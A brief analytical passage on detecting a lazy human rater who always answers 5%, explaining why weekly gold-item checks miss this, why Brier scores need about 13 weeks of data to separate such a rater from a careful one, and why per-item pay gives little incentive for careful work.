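The weekly checks miss a rater who answers 5% every time, because the labels on that week's 50 gold items add up to 2.5, never change and never contradict each other. Brier scores can separate this rater from a careful one, but one week of data is too little. On 50 gold items, the expected difference in score is about 0.009, which is smaller than its standard error of 0.012. After 13 weeks and 650 gold items, the difference is 2.8 times its standard error, so the team should review Brier scores quarterly.

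Pay alone is unlikely to prevent this behavior. At 20 cents per gold item, the careful rater would earn only $1.23 more over those 13 weeks than the rater who always says 5%.
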